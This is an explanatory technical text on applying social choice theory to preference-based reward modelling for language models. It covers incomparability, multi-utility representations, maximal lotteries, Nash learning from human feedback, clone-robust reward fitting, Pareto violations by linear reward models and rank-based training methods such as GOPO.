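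Dorr and colleagues argue that if two things can both be assessed for goodness, one must be at least as good as the other, so they can always be compared. Part of their evidence is that some everyday inferences sound valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better." If papers could be incomparable, the first half could be true and the second false. Similar inferences also sound valid with words like "beautiful", which cover many dimensions. Some of Dorr and colleagues' other arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to those arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*.

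The everyday inferences are good evidence about the word "better", but a developer can accept them and still leave pairs unranked. Dorr and colleagues themselves set aside phrases such as "at least as edifying and entertaining as". Suppose *The Lord of the Rings* entertains readers more, while the philosophy book *Reasons and Persons* teaches them more. Then neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Developers can compare answers in the same way using "at least as accurate and clear as", whatever they think about "better".

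### Ranking only where every utility agrees

The *Pareto order* ranks one option at least as high as another when it is at least as good on every criterion. It leaves a pair unranked whenever each option is better than the other on some criterion. A less cautious approach uses a set of utility functions or weightings and ranks two options only when every member of the set ranks them the same way.

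Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that doesn't assume that people can compare every pair of alternatives. Danan and colleagues state a later theorem, which they credit to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and preferences between lotteries satisfy the usual axioms except completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

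$$p \text{ is at least as good as } q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The preferences are complete exactly when a single utility function is enough.

Without lotteries, the conditions are weaker still. Evren and Ok (2011) show in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that a set of utilities can represent any transitive relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. One such set contains a function *u_a* for each option *a*, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as *a* and 0 to the rest. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity *x* scores 1 on every function where *y* does. Conversely, if *x* never scores below *y*, then *x* scores 1 on *u_y*, as *y* does, so *x* is at least as good as *y*.

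The number of verdicts falls as the set grows. Suppose a judge scores four answers for accuracy and clarity, each out of ten: K = (8, 3), L = (5, 5), M = (3, 8) and N = (4, 4). Accuracy has weight *w* and clarity has weight 1 − *w*.

| Values of *w* in the set | Ranked pairs, out of 6 | Unranked pairs | Answers that no other beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 only | 6 | none | K |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | 5 | L and M | K |
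| 0.45 to 0.75 | 4 | L and M, K and M | K, M |
| 0.3 to 0.75 | 3 | every pair among K, L and M | K, L, M |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | all except L and N | K, L, M |

The last row is the Pareto order, in which L beats N and no other pair is ranked. In the third row, as in the small-improvement argument, raising K's accuracy from 8 to 8.1 makes K better than before but still leaves it unranked against M. Raising the accuracy to 9.2 puts K above M at every weight in the set.

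The set of weights could represent a true weight that nobody knows, the possible precise meanings of a vague word, or real incomparability. The calculation is the same in each case, but only the first gives the developer a reason to collect evidence that would narrow the set. The endpoints also need a justification, because starting the range at 0.55 instead of 0.45 ranks K above M.

A developer who needs one answer must also decide what counts as an acceptable choice. Amartya Sen distinguished *optimisation*, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from *maximisation*, which requires only that no other option is better. In the third row, no answer is optimal, but K and M are both maximal. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule requires an option to be best by at least one relevant consideration. If each weight counts as a consideration, this rules out L in every row, even where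 L is maximal, because K or M has a higher sum at every weight.

### Training on unranked pairs

A judge may report that G is incomparable to both F and F+. If the developer records each of these verdicts as half a win for each answer, the data are the same as in the Bradley–Terry example, and the fit puts G halfway between F+ and F. If the developer drops these pairs, no comparison involves G, so the data don't determine its utility relative to the others. A neural network will still give G a number, based on whatever features G shares with other texts.

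Training the policy directly on the ranked pairs doesn't fully avoid the problem. Let *q*(*a*) be the factor by which training changes the probability of answer *a*. For the policy to shift from F to F+, *q*(F+)/*q*(F) must be above 1. But

$$\frac{q(F^+)}{q(F)} \;=\; \frac{q(F^+)}{q(G)} \times \frac{q(G)}{q(F)},$$

so at least one of the two ratios on the right must also be above 1. The policy can't learn the one justified preference without changing how often it produces G relative to F+ or F. This may do no harm. If each answer starts with a probability of a third and training moves all of F's share to F+, G still appears a third of the time. Producing F+ twice as often as G doesn't commit anyone to the view that F+ is better. Training on a reward gap between F+ and G is harder to defend, because the policy will keep moving towards the higher reward as far as the drift penalty allows.

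Choosing at random between unranked options can also leave someone with a worse option than they started with. Someone who swaps F+ for G, and later G for F, has made two permissible swaps and ended up with F, the version with the typing error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection in the case of careers, and one reply is that constantly switching careers defeats the purpose of having one. That reply doesn't apply to a model that receives thousands of separate updates. Developers can reduce the risk by including direct comparisons between F+ and F.

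### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

A majority cycle is different from a missing verdict. In the earlier three-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every pair has a verdict, but no option beats both of the others, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three equal utilities. With F, F+ and G, two of the three verdicts are missing, and the remaining one creates no cycle.

One way to handle a cycle is to choose a probability for each option instead of a winner. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities such that no option, and no other lottery, beats it on average. Let *M_ab* be the number of voters who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*. The lottery π is maximal if

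$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,M_{ab} \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every option } b.$$

In the three-voter cycle, every margin is one vote. The lottery's average margin is π(C) − π(B) against A, π(A) − π(C) against B and π(B) − π(A) against C. All three are at least zero only if the probabilities are equal, so each option gets a third.

The probabilities change when the margins differ. Suppose 40 voters rank the options A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A and 20 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 80 to 20 and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives A 60 per cent and B and C 20 per cent each, which ties with every option. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets the highest probability because B beats C, the only option that beats A, by the largest margin. The Borda count puts B first because the same win raises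 B's total.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the five-voter example, the winner is A, whether or not C is in the set. Partly for this reason, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the usual reward model with maximal lotteries. They also cite a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that no other rule of this kind satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions.

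Miroslav Dudík and colleagues arrived at the same idea in machine learning and called it the *von Neumann winner*, a distribution over options that wins at least half its comparisons with every option. Both names refer to an equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer scores the margin of victory. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this equilibrium exists.

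Maximal lotteries also handle the two medical answers sensibly. With candour and kindness as the voters, F+ beats F by two votes and the other pairs are tied. Every mixture of F+ and G is then a maximal lottery, and F never appears. This avoids ranking F+ against G, but only because the two criteria have equal votes. Adding a third criterion that favours G would give G all the probability.

Maximal lotteries therefore still make trade-offs by counting every vote equally, however strongly the voter feels. With two options and a 51 to 49 split, the majority's option gets all the probability. If criteria take the place of voters, accuracy and brevity count equally unless the developer chooses weights.

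### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards such an equilibrium. It uses a preference model to estimate how often people would choose one response over another, rather than giving each response a single reward. The developer then looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approximates a maximal lottery. The approximation is less accurate if the developer also penalises drift from a reference model.

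In this kind of training, a response's value depends on the policy's current outputs. Suppose the policy in the three-voter cycle produces A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each. Against a random response from this policy, C wins 57 per cent of the time, A 50 and B 43, so training makes C more common. B's win rate then rises, and as B becomes more common, A's rises too. The updates can keep going around the cycle, so algorithms need some way to damp or average them. When the policy produces each response a third of the time, each wins half the time and training favours none of them.

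Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning achieves optimal guarantees for average utility. Even so, it can lose some utility, because the earlier limit on rules that get only one comparison from each annotator still applies.

### A target set for several criteria

A von Neumann winner uses one overall preference share for each pair, so the developer must already have combined the criteria. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping them separate. Its example compares two self-driving policies, A for comfort and B for speed. Overall, 60 per cent of people preferred A, so A is the von Neumann winner. But a majority preferred an even random mixture of the two to either policy alone, which is impossible if a mixture's share is the average of its parts' shares. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that people liked the mixture because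 it did acceptably on both criteria. They therefore assume that this averaging holds on each criterion, but not overall.

In place of weights, the developer specifies a *target set* *S* of acceptable results. Each result is a list of preference shares, one per criterion. The *Blackwell winner*, which takes its name from the mathematician David Blackwell, is the distribution whose worst result is closest to the target:

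$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\text{distance}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big),$$

where *P*(π, π′) lists the shares that π wins against a rival π′.

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B for comfort and 70 per cent prefer B to A for speed. The target is a share of at least 40 per cent on both criteria against any rival. A alone gets only 30 per cent for speed against B, and B alone gets only 30 per cent for comfort against A, so neither meets the target. An even mixture of A and B is the only mixture that does, with 40 per cent for comfort and 60 per cent for speed against A, and the reverse against B.

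A weighted sum of the shares can't single out this mixture. A wins outright if comfort has more than half the weight, B wins outright if speed does, and every mixture ties if the weights are equal. Bhatia and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of shares has a target set that reproduces it, but that for some target sets, no weights pick out the same winner.

In their user study, people compared self-driving policies on criteria such as safety and aggressiveness, and the Blackwell winner did better on overall preferences than the von Neumann winner, though one driving study is weak evidence about chatbots. The amount of data required is also a problem for language models. With *d* options and *k* criteria, reaching a worst-case error of ε takes about *d*²*k*/ε² random comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 16 responses, three criteria and an error of 0.05, that is roughly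 300,000 comparisons for one prompt.

The target set replaces the weights with other decisions about trade-offs. A floor of 40 per cent on both criteria means that no amount of comfort can make up for a speed share of 39 per cent. Another example set requires at least 30 per cent on each and a total of at least 90, so above the floor, a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on the other. If no mixture reaches the target, the developer's distance measure determines how a shortfall in comfort compares with one in speed. Preference shares depend on what judges notice, though not on the units of the underlying scores. If most people notice a slightly smoother ride and few notice a dangerous manoeuvre, equal floors will protect smoothness better than safety.

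## How the compared options and the form of the reward model change the result

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score if the comparisons cover every pair in fixed proportions and each response has its own adjustable utility. Neither condition holds in practice. Some kinds of response appear far more often in the data than others. A reward model also calculates every score with the same network, so training can't raise one score without shifting others. Uneven data can reverse the order of two responses, and a reward model that can't adjust each score separately can do so even when every voter agrees on the order.

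### Copies and repeated comparisons

In the five-voter example (three rankings of A, B, C and two of B, C, A), both methods put B first if each response appears once in the comparison set. But B's lead depends on how much of the set consists of C, which everyone ranks below B. If *D*(C) is C's share of the set, and a response's tie with itself counts as half a win, then

$$\text{Borda}(B)-\text{Borda}(A) \;=\; 0.5\,D(C)-0.1,$$

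so B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the set.

Suppose the model that writes the responses produces three more versions of A that differ only in wording, and the voters have no preference among the versions. C then falls from a third of the compared options to a sixth, and A moves ahead of B in Borda score, 0.53 to 0.52. Adding three versions of B instead would also put A first, because A beats each of them by three votes to two. The Bradley–Terry order changes in the same way, since the theorem holds for any comparison set.

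Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give a similar example in which the voters also make logistic errors. Response *c* narrowly beats *a* but usually loses to *b*, so a second copy of *c* hurts *a* and helps *b*:

| | Win rate with one copy of *c* | Win rate with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ***b*** | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ***c*** | 0.47 | 0.48 |

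Comparing some pairs more often than others can also change the winner. If the five voters compare A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, A wins 12 of its 20 comparisons and B wins 11 of 20. The Bradley–Terry fit now puts A 0.12 above B, whereas it put B 0.31 above A when all pairs were compared equally often.

When pairs appear unevenly, the two methods can also disagree, because a Bradley–Terry fit, unlike a count of wins, accounts for the strength of an option's opponents. Suppose X has a utility of 1 and is mostly compared with a response with a utility of 3, while Y has a utility of 0.5 and is mostly compared with one with a utility of −2. X wins about 12 per cent of these comparisons and Y wins about 92 per cent. Counting wins favours Y, but a Bradley–Terry fit with enough comparisons linking the four responses correctly ranks X higher.

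That works because the example has one shared utility and logistic errors. Under these assumptions, neither copies nor uneven comparisons bias the fitted utilities. Copies and uneven comparisons matter when voters disagree in a way that no single set of utilities can reproduce. The fit must then get some pairs wrong, and it makes smaller errors on the pairs that appear most often.

### A fit that discounts near-copies

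Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases depends on how developers sample and filter the responses as well as on what people prefer. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but there is no natural cut-off for how similar two responses must be to count as the same answer.

In voting theory, a rule is *independent of clones* if adding duplicates of a candidate doesn't change which candidate wins, except perhaps by replacing the winner with its own duplicate. The Borda count fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to rewards, measuring the distance between two responses by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response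 within ε of an existing one has two effects:

- The two neighbours get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing reward changes by more than δ.

The condition applies only when the observed preference shares match the population's, because extra comparisons of a near-copy may otherwise provide useful data.

The standard fit fails this condition. The proposed replacement gives each response a weight *w*(*a*), the fraction of the embedding space that lies closer to *a* than to any other response in the set. It then minimises

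$$-\sum_{a,b} w(a)\,w(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b)\,\log\sigma(r_a-r_b) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r_a^2.$$

For example, suppose the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the one at (1, 1), changes the weights to 0.34 for the first corner, 0.24 for the second and 0.42 for the two neighbours together. The copy takes most of its neighbour's weight and little from the others, and it takes even less from them if it is closer to its neighbour. If voters' utilities change gradually with distance, the copy has nearly the same preference shares as the original, so the loss and the rewards barely change.

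The weighted fit ranks responses by a Borda score in which each rival counts in proportion to its weight. If the four versions of A in the five-voter example shared A's original weight, C would still have a third of the total weight and B would still win.

This replaces one dependence on the comparison set with another. The weights depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer must now specify when two responses count as close. An embedding might place two medical answers close together because they differ only in the recommended dose, even though one is much better than the other. A strange response may get a large weight simply because no others are near it.

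Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained neural networks on one dataset without extra near-copies and a second with them. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The weighted fit gave each topic about the same reward on both. The researchers chose a case in which near-copies cause problems, and they say it doesn't show how common such problems are. The test also measures how stable the rewards are, not how good they are.

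Exact copies of an option don't affect maximal lotteries, the randomised alternative to a single reward. But Halpern and colleagues report that a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original.

### Unanimous preferences that a linear reward reverses

When each response has its own utility, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the Pareto axiom because the Borda count does, so it never reverses a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features.

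Ge and colleagues' *linear social choice* model represents each response as a list of features **x** and sets its reward to θ · **x**, where θ contains one weight per feature. Each voter also ranks responses by a linear function of these features, but the developer doesn't know the voters' functions. This simplifies a reward model that keeps a pretrained language model fixed and trains only a final layer on its embeddings. Ge and colleagues prove that for a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, the best-fitting reward can rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the other. Their example has six responses, three of which are near-copies of the other three.

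*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a simpler case of one voter and three responses. If we choose convenient numbers, the voter scores responses with the weights (0.5, 1). The responses are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−0.1, 0.1), so their scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and the correct order is *a*, *c*, *b*. The developer fits the reward to all three comparisons but restricts θ to a length of 1.

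The voter's own weights, scaled to that length, would be (0.45, 0.89). But the lowest loss comes from weights of about (1.00, 0.06), which put *b* above *c*:

| Correct preference | Distance between the responses | Loss with the voter's weights | Loss with the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 1 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| *a* over *c* | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| *c* over *b* | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
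| Total | | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Ranking *c* and *b* in the wrong order adds only 0.07 to the loss, because they are so close together that no permitted weights can give them very different rewards, while widening the gaps between *a* and the other two reduces the loss by 0.40. Because the length of θ is fixed, fitting can change only its direction, and the result favours the gaps that reduce the loss most. Comparisons have more influence on the fit when the responses are far apart or when several comparisons point in a common direction, as the two involving *a* do here.

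Even if developers don't impose such a budget, disagreement between voters can create one and cause the same problem. If some voters prefer *a* to *b* and others prefer *b* to *a*, a very large reward gap in either direction increases the model's loss. When the contested pairs differ in enough directions, this increase in loss limits every weight.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Two or three principles often agree completely, which large groups of people rarely do. They assume that each principle corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. This is a simplification, but research on language models suggests it is roughly right for some concepts.

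A four-response version of their construction shows what can go wrong. Suppose the features are each response's true scores, out of ten, for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses are compared, the more helpful one gets two votes and the more harmless one gets one. Response J+ is a slightly better version of response J.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Bradley–Terry reward, with J set to 0 |
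|---|---|---|---|
| **J** | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| **J+** | 4.1 | 9.2 | −0.01 |
| **Q** | 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| **R** | 9 | 4 | 0.88 |

J+ is better than J on both principles but gets a lower reward. The fitted weights are 0.084 per mark of helpfulness and −0.091 per mark of harmlessness, so the reward falls as harmlessness rises.

This happens because the votes don't show how large a difference is. Q and R each beat J by two votes to one, but Q is only one mark more helpful than J, while R is five marks more helpful. A reward based on helpfulness alone would have to make R's lead over J five times as large as Q's. Q is four marks less harmless than J and R is five marks less harmless, so penalising harmlessness raises Q almost as much as R. R's lead over J is then only about twice Q's. The comparison between J+ and J can't prevent this because the two are so close.

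Counting that comparison three times would be enough to put J+ above J. Scaling every difference between two responses to length 1 would also do so, with weights of about 1.6 for helpfulness and 0.36 for harmlessness.

A positive weighted sum of the true criterion scores can't fail this way, because J+ scores higher than J on every criterion. For linear rewards, the converse also holds. If some improvements would please every voter, then a reward that agrees with the voters on all such improvements, including those missing from the data, must be a weighted sum of the voters' own reward functions with no negative weights. This is close to Harsanyi's conclusion, but it doesn't rely on preferences over lotteries.

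A developer who has the true scores can therefore rule out the failure by forbidding negative weights, but this doesn't ensure a sensible trade-off. In the example, the best fit without negative weights gives harmlessness a weight of zero. The guarantee also covers only the scores that go into the sum, so a judge who misreads a response can still reverse a unanimous preference.

### Larger models and more even data

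Hollender and Kraiczy show that no fixed amount of flexibility in the reward model is always enough to solve the problem. For polynomial rewards of degree *d*, they construct a counterexample with *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten.

They first place the responses so that a simple linear function gives each one its ideal utility and no other polynomial of the permitted degree does. This function decreases as either voter's score rises, like a weighted sum in which helpfulness and harmlessness both count against a response. They then add a near-copy of one response that is slightly better for both voters. If the difference between the two is small enough, the best fit barely moves, so the better version still gets the lower reward.

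A similar but longer argument covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. For every fixed width of at least two, with a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, there is a set of responses for which the fitted network scores one response above another that everyone prefers.

These results take a fixed model and show that it fails on some dataset. For any given dataset, however, a large enough network can give each response its own utility, and the Bradley–Terry fit then respects every unanimous preference if the voters have compared all the pairs. Flexibility therefore helps with the responses in the data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other responses.

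For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy find that the fit respects unanimity everywhere in the feature space if at least two voters want different things and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Under these conditions, each voter's part of the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that voter's own weights. If θ reversed an improvement that every voter wants, the developer could rotate it towards that improvement so that its angle to every voter's weights became smaller and its length stayed the same. This would reduce every part of the loss, so the original θ couldn't have been the best fit.

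Covering directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths differ systematically between directions. Rescaling easily equalises the lengths, but covering more directions may require new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions may also not correspond to any difference between real texts.

Even with perfectly uniform data, the fit can contradict consistent majority preferences. It's unclear whether that is a fault. If votes split 51 to 49 per cent, following the majority means ignoring the minority completely, and a shift of two percentage points reverses the whole reward, so a developer may prefer a compromise.

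### Fitting rewards to unanimous and majority preferences

Ge and colleagues change the rule instead of the data. They first try rules that use only the majority's choice in each pair. One of these, Copeland's rule, satisfies the Pareto axiom when rewards are unrestricted, but they prove that every rule of this kind can violate the axiom when the reward must be linear.

The rule they propose instead, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, builds the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the remaining response with the highest Copeland score, provided some linear reward fits the ranking so far, including that response, and respects every unanimous preference. If none does, the rule tries the response with the next-highest score. The final ranking satisfies the Pareto axiom and follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so.

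This can require a separate calculation for nearly every pair of responses. It also produces nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, as Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Ge and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that every voter's ranking is linear in the features, which a developer can't check without complete rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues also report an incorrect vector in the proof that linear fits can reverse unanimous preferences, but say it can be corrected.

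Their own method starts from a reward of the form θ · **x** + ε, where ε is a separate adjustment for each response. A *linear programme*, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds the smallest total adjustment that gives the preferred response a higher reward in every pair with a unanimous preference and in almost every pair with a majority preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles.

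The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so the developer has to score new responses with θ alone. A second version of the programme therefore also penalises the pairs that θ alone would rank wrongly.

They tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which a language model wrote statements for groups of people discussing political questions. In each group, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 features. The table shows how often θ alone went against the group's preferences:

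| | New method | Linear Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| All of these combined | 1.39% | 17.51% |

The improvement is large, but Nasipuri and colleagues counted these violations on the same pairs they used for fitting. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a method that directly optimizes for fewer violations can avoid many of them without learning anything that applies to new statements. Many of the majority violations may also result from a different aim rather than an error, because a Bradley–Terry fit with free utilities follows the Borda count, which can overrule majorities.

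The advantage on unanimous preferences also depended on the number of features. When the researchers compressed the features for the same number of questions, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method:

| Features | New method | Linear Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 250 | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 5.07% | 3.34% |
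| 768 | 0.44% | 2.24% |

The new method still had fewer violations overall at every size, because it did better on majorities. These results don't settle which method is better for a developer who mainly wants to protect unanimous preferences. They do show that reversals of unanimous preferences happen with real rankings as well as in constructed examples, and that both methods reverse fewer when they have more features.

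### The limits of richer features

Extra features also reveal more disagreement. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* is the remaining error in matching the preferences that the features can distinguish, which may be impossible for any single reward to avoid.

Their example has the same preference shares as the earlier three-voter cycle. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the average preference for every pair is 50–50. A constant reward matches these averages exactly, so the whole loss is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but no reward can match the cycle. The avoidable loss for each pair is about 0.057 in both cases.

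Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Adding dimensions to the embedding lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that the best number depends on the dataset, and show that training the embedding and the reward together isn't guaranteed to find it.

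But cycles alone can't explain why the total would rise. If the final layer can compute any function of the features, its output doesn't have to depend on the new ones, so the lowest achievable loss can't increase. A rise in the total must come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward. A developer who sees worse results with a richer embedding should check for overfitting before blaming disagreement between annotators.

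### What the constructions imply for large reward models

The proofs that linear rewards, polynomials and small networks can reverse unanimous preferences don't directly apply to the reward models used to train chatbots. Those models have many layers, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the embedding along with the final layer. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks used in current language models. Even if they are right, the result would show only that some datasets cause a reversal in each model, which leaves open whether ordinary datasets do.

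The mechanism could still matter in large models. Every reward model scores new responses with parameters fitted to other comparisons, and training reduces the loss most where differences are large or common. The model is most likely to mis-score small improvements that everyone would welcome but few comparisons isolate, such as correcting one wrong figure in a long answer. A developer can test for this by making pairs of responses that differ only in one clear improvement, keeping them out of the training data, and counting how often the better response gets the lower reward.

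## Ranks and win rates as rewards in language-model training

A developer can train on comparisons without first fitting a reward scale to them. Several methods from 2026 reward a response for its rank in the rollout group or for the share of comparisons it wins there. Both rewards are Borda scores computed against the model's own current responses. Comparisons mostly did better than absolute scores in the experiments, but nearly all of the experiments also changed something else.

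### Evenly spaced ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, kept the training procedure of GRPO but replaced its standardised rewards with ranks. If response *i* has place ρ_*i* in a group of *G*, with place 1 for the highest reward, its advantage is

$$A_i \;=\; 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}.$$

In a group of eight responses, GOPO's advantages run from 2 down to −2 in steps of 0.57. A response ranked ρ_*i* beats *G* − ρ_*i* of its *G* − 1 rivals, so its advantage is four times the share of rivals it beats, minus 2. GOPO is therefore a Borda count with the reward model as the only voter.

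Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, the order of their rewards is more trustworthy than the gaps between them. In the earlier examples, GRPO gives the middle response an advantage of +0.59 when the three rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and −0.59 when they are 1, 0.1 and 0, while GOPO gives it 0 in both cases.

Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GOPO and with GRPO on summarisation and chat, with eight responses sampled for each prompt. GPT-5 then compared responses from the two versions at the same training step. With the largest model (8 billion parameters), GOPO won 57 per cent of comparisons on average for summarisation and 53 per cent for chat. Across all sizes, its individual win rates ranged from 46 to 62 per cent. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

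This doesn't isolate the effect of ranks, because GOPO's advantages are also larger. Their mean square is 4(*G* + 1)/(3(*G* − 1)), which is 1.71 for a group of eight, while GRPO's is 1. Choi and colleagues prove that the squared noise in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, grows in proportion to this mean square if the noise in different responses is uncorrelated. They also report that GOPO drifts from the reference model faster. Larger steps could therefore explain part of the gain, especially the halved training time.

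GOPO also scored a higher average reward than GRPO on the reward model whose magnitudes it ignores, which suggests faster training more than a better target. A fairer test would scale the ranks to run from about 1.53 to −1.53, so that their mean square matches that of GRPO's advantages. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its updates, would cancel part of the difference in step size, but larger advantages would still have more weight relative to the drift penalty.

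### An outside test on mathematics

In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two rewards: whether the final answer was correct, and the score a second model gave the reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests.

| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 37.4% | 36.0% |
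| Reasoning score only | 36.4% | 37.1% |

Ranks did slightly better with the learned score and slightly worse with the checked answer. That fits the argument for GOPO, but each result comes from a single training run and the differences are about one percentage point. GOPO's formula also gives every response a different rank, so with a yes-or-no reward it gives different ranks to answers that are equally right or wrong.

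G3PO ranks responses by correctness first and uses the reasoning score only to break ties, so it is a serial dictatorship. It reached 42.1 per cent, compared with 39.5 for the best weighted sum of the two rewards, which put a weight of 0.8 on correctness, and 37.6 for standardising each reward separately before adding them. Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to giving correctness strict priority.

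Their own analysis casts doubt on this. They note that if reasoning scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 0.5 on correctness puts every correct answer above every wrong one. The sum with a weight of 0.8 on correctness therefore ranks each group exactly as G3PO does. The 2.6-point difference between them must come from something other than the ranking, such as luck or the spacing or size of the advantages.

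### Win rates on each criterion

GOPO starts from one reward per response. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start from the criteria. A judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion, and a response's reward is

$$R_i \;=\; \sum_m w_m \left(\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y^{(m)}_{ij}\right),$$

where *y* is 1 if response *i* beats response *j* on criterion *m* and 0 otherwise. The part in brackets is the response's Borda score on one criterion. The reward is therefore a weighted Borda count, with the criteria as voters.

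The weights change during training. The model starts with one criterion, and the developer adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. This schedule, called the *curriculum*, is meant to stop the model from exploiting a fixed rubric. In a pilot experiment that gave some reason for the schedule, Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps.

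The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, so training used no human labels and no stronger model. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the whole method works, but it doesn't show whether comparisons were the reason, because the annotators didn't see stories from a model trained on absolute scores.

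FictionBench, a story-writing test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, does include that comparison. The full method beat the starting model 73.9 per cent of the time, against 57.5 per cent for training on absolute rubric scores. Motwani and colleagues also trained with each component alone:

| FictionBench win rate | Whole rubric from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
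| Comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Using comparisons instead of absolute scores raised the result by 12.1 points without the curriculum and 18.2 with it. The curriculum lowered the result by 1.8 points with absolute scores and raised it by 4.3 with comparisons, so most of the gain on this test came from comparisons. The curriculum's effect is also uncertain, because the full method's result ranged from 73.9 to 81.0 per cent depending on the order of the criteria. On another writing test, comparisons without the curriculum scored 82.0 and the full method scored 80.9.

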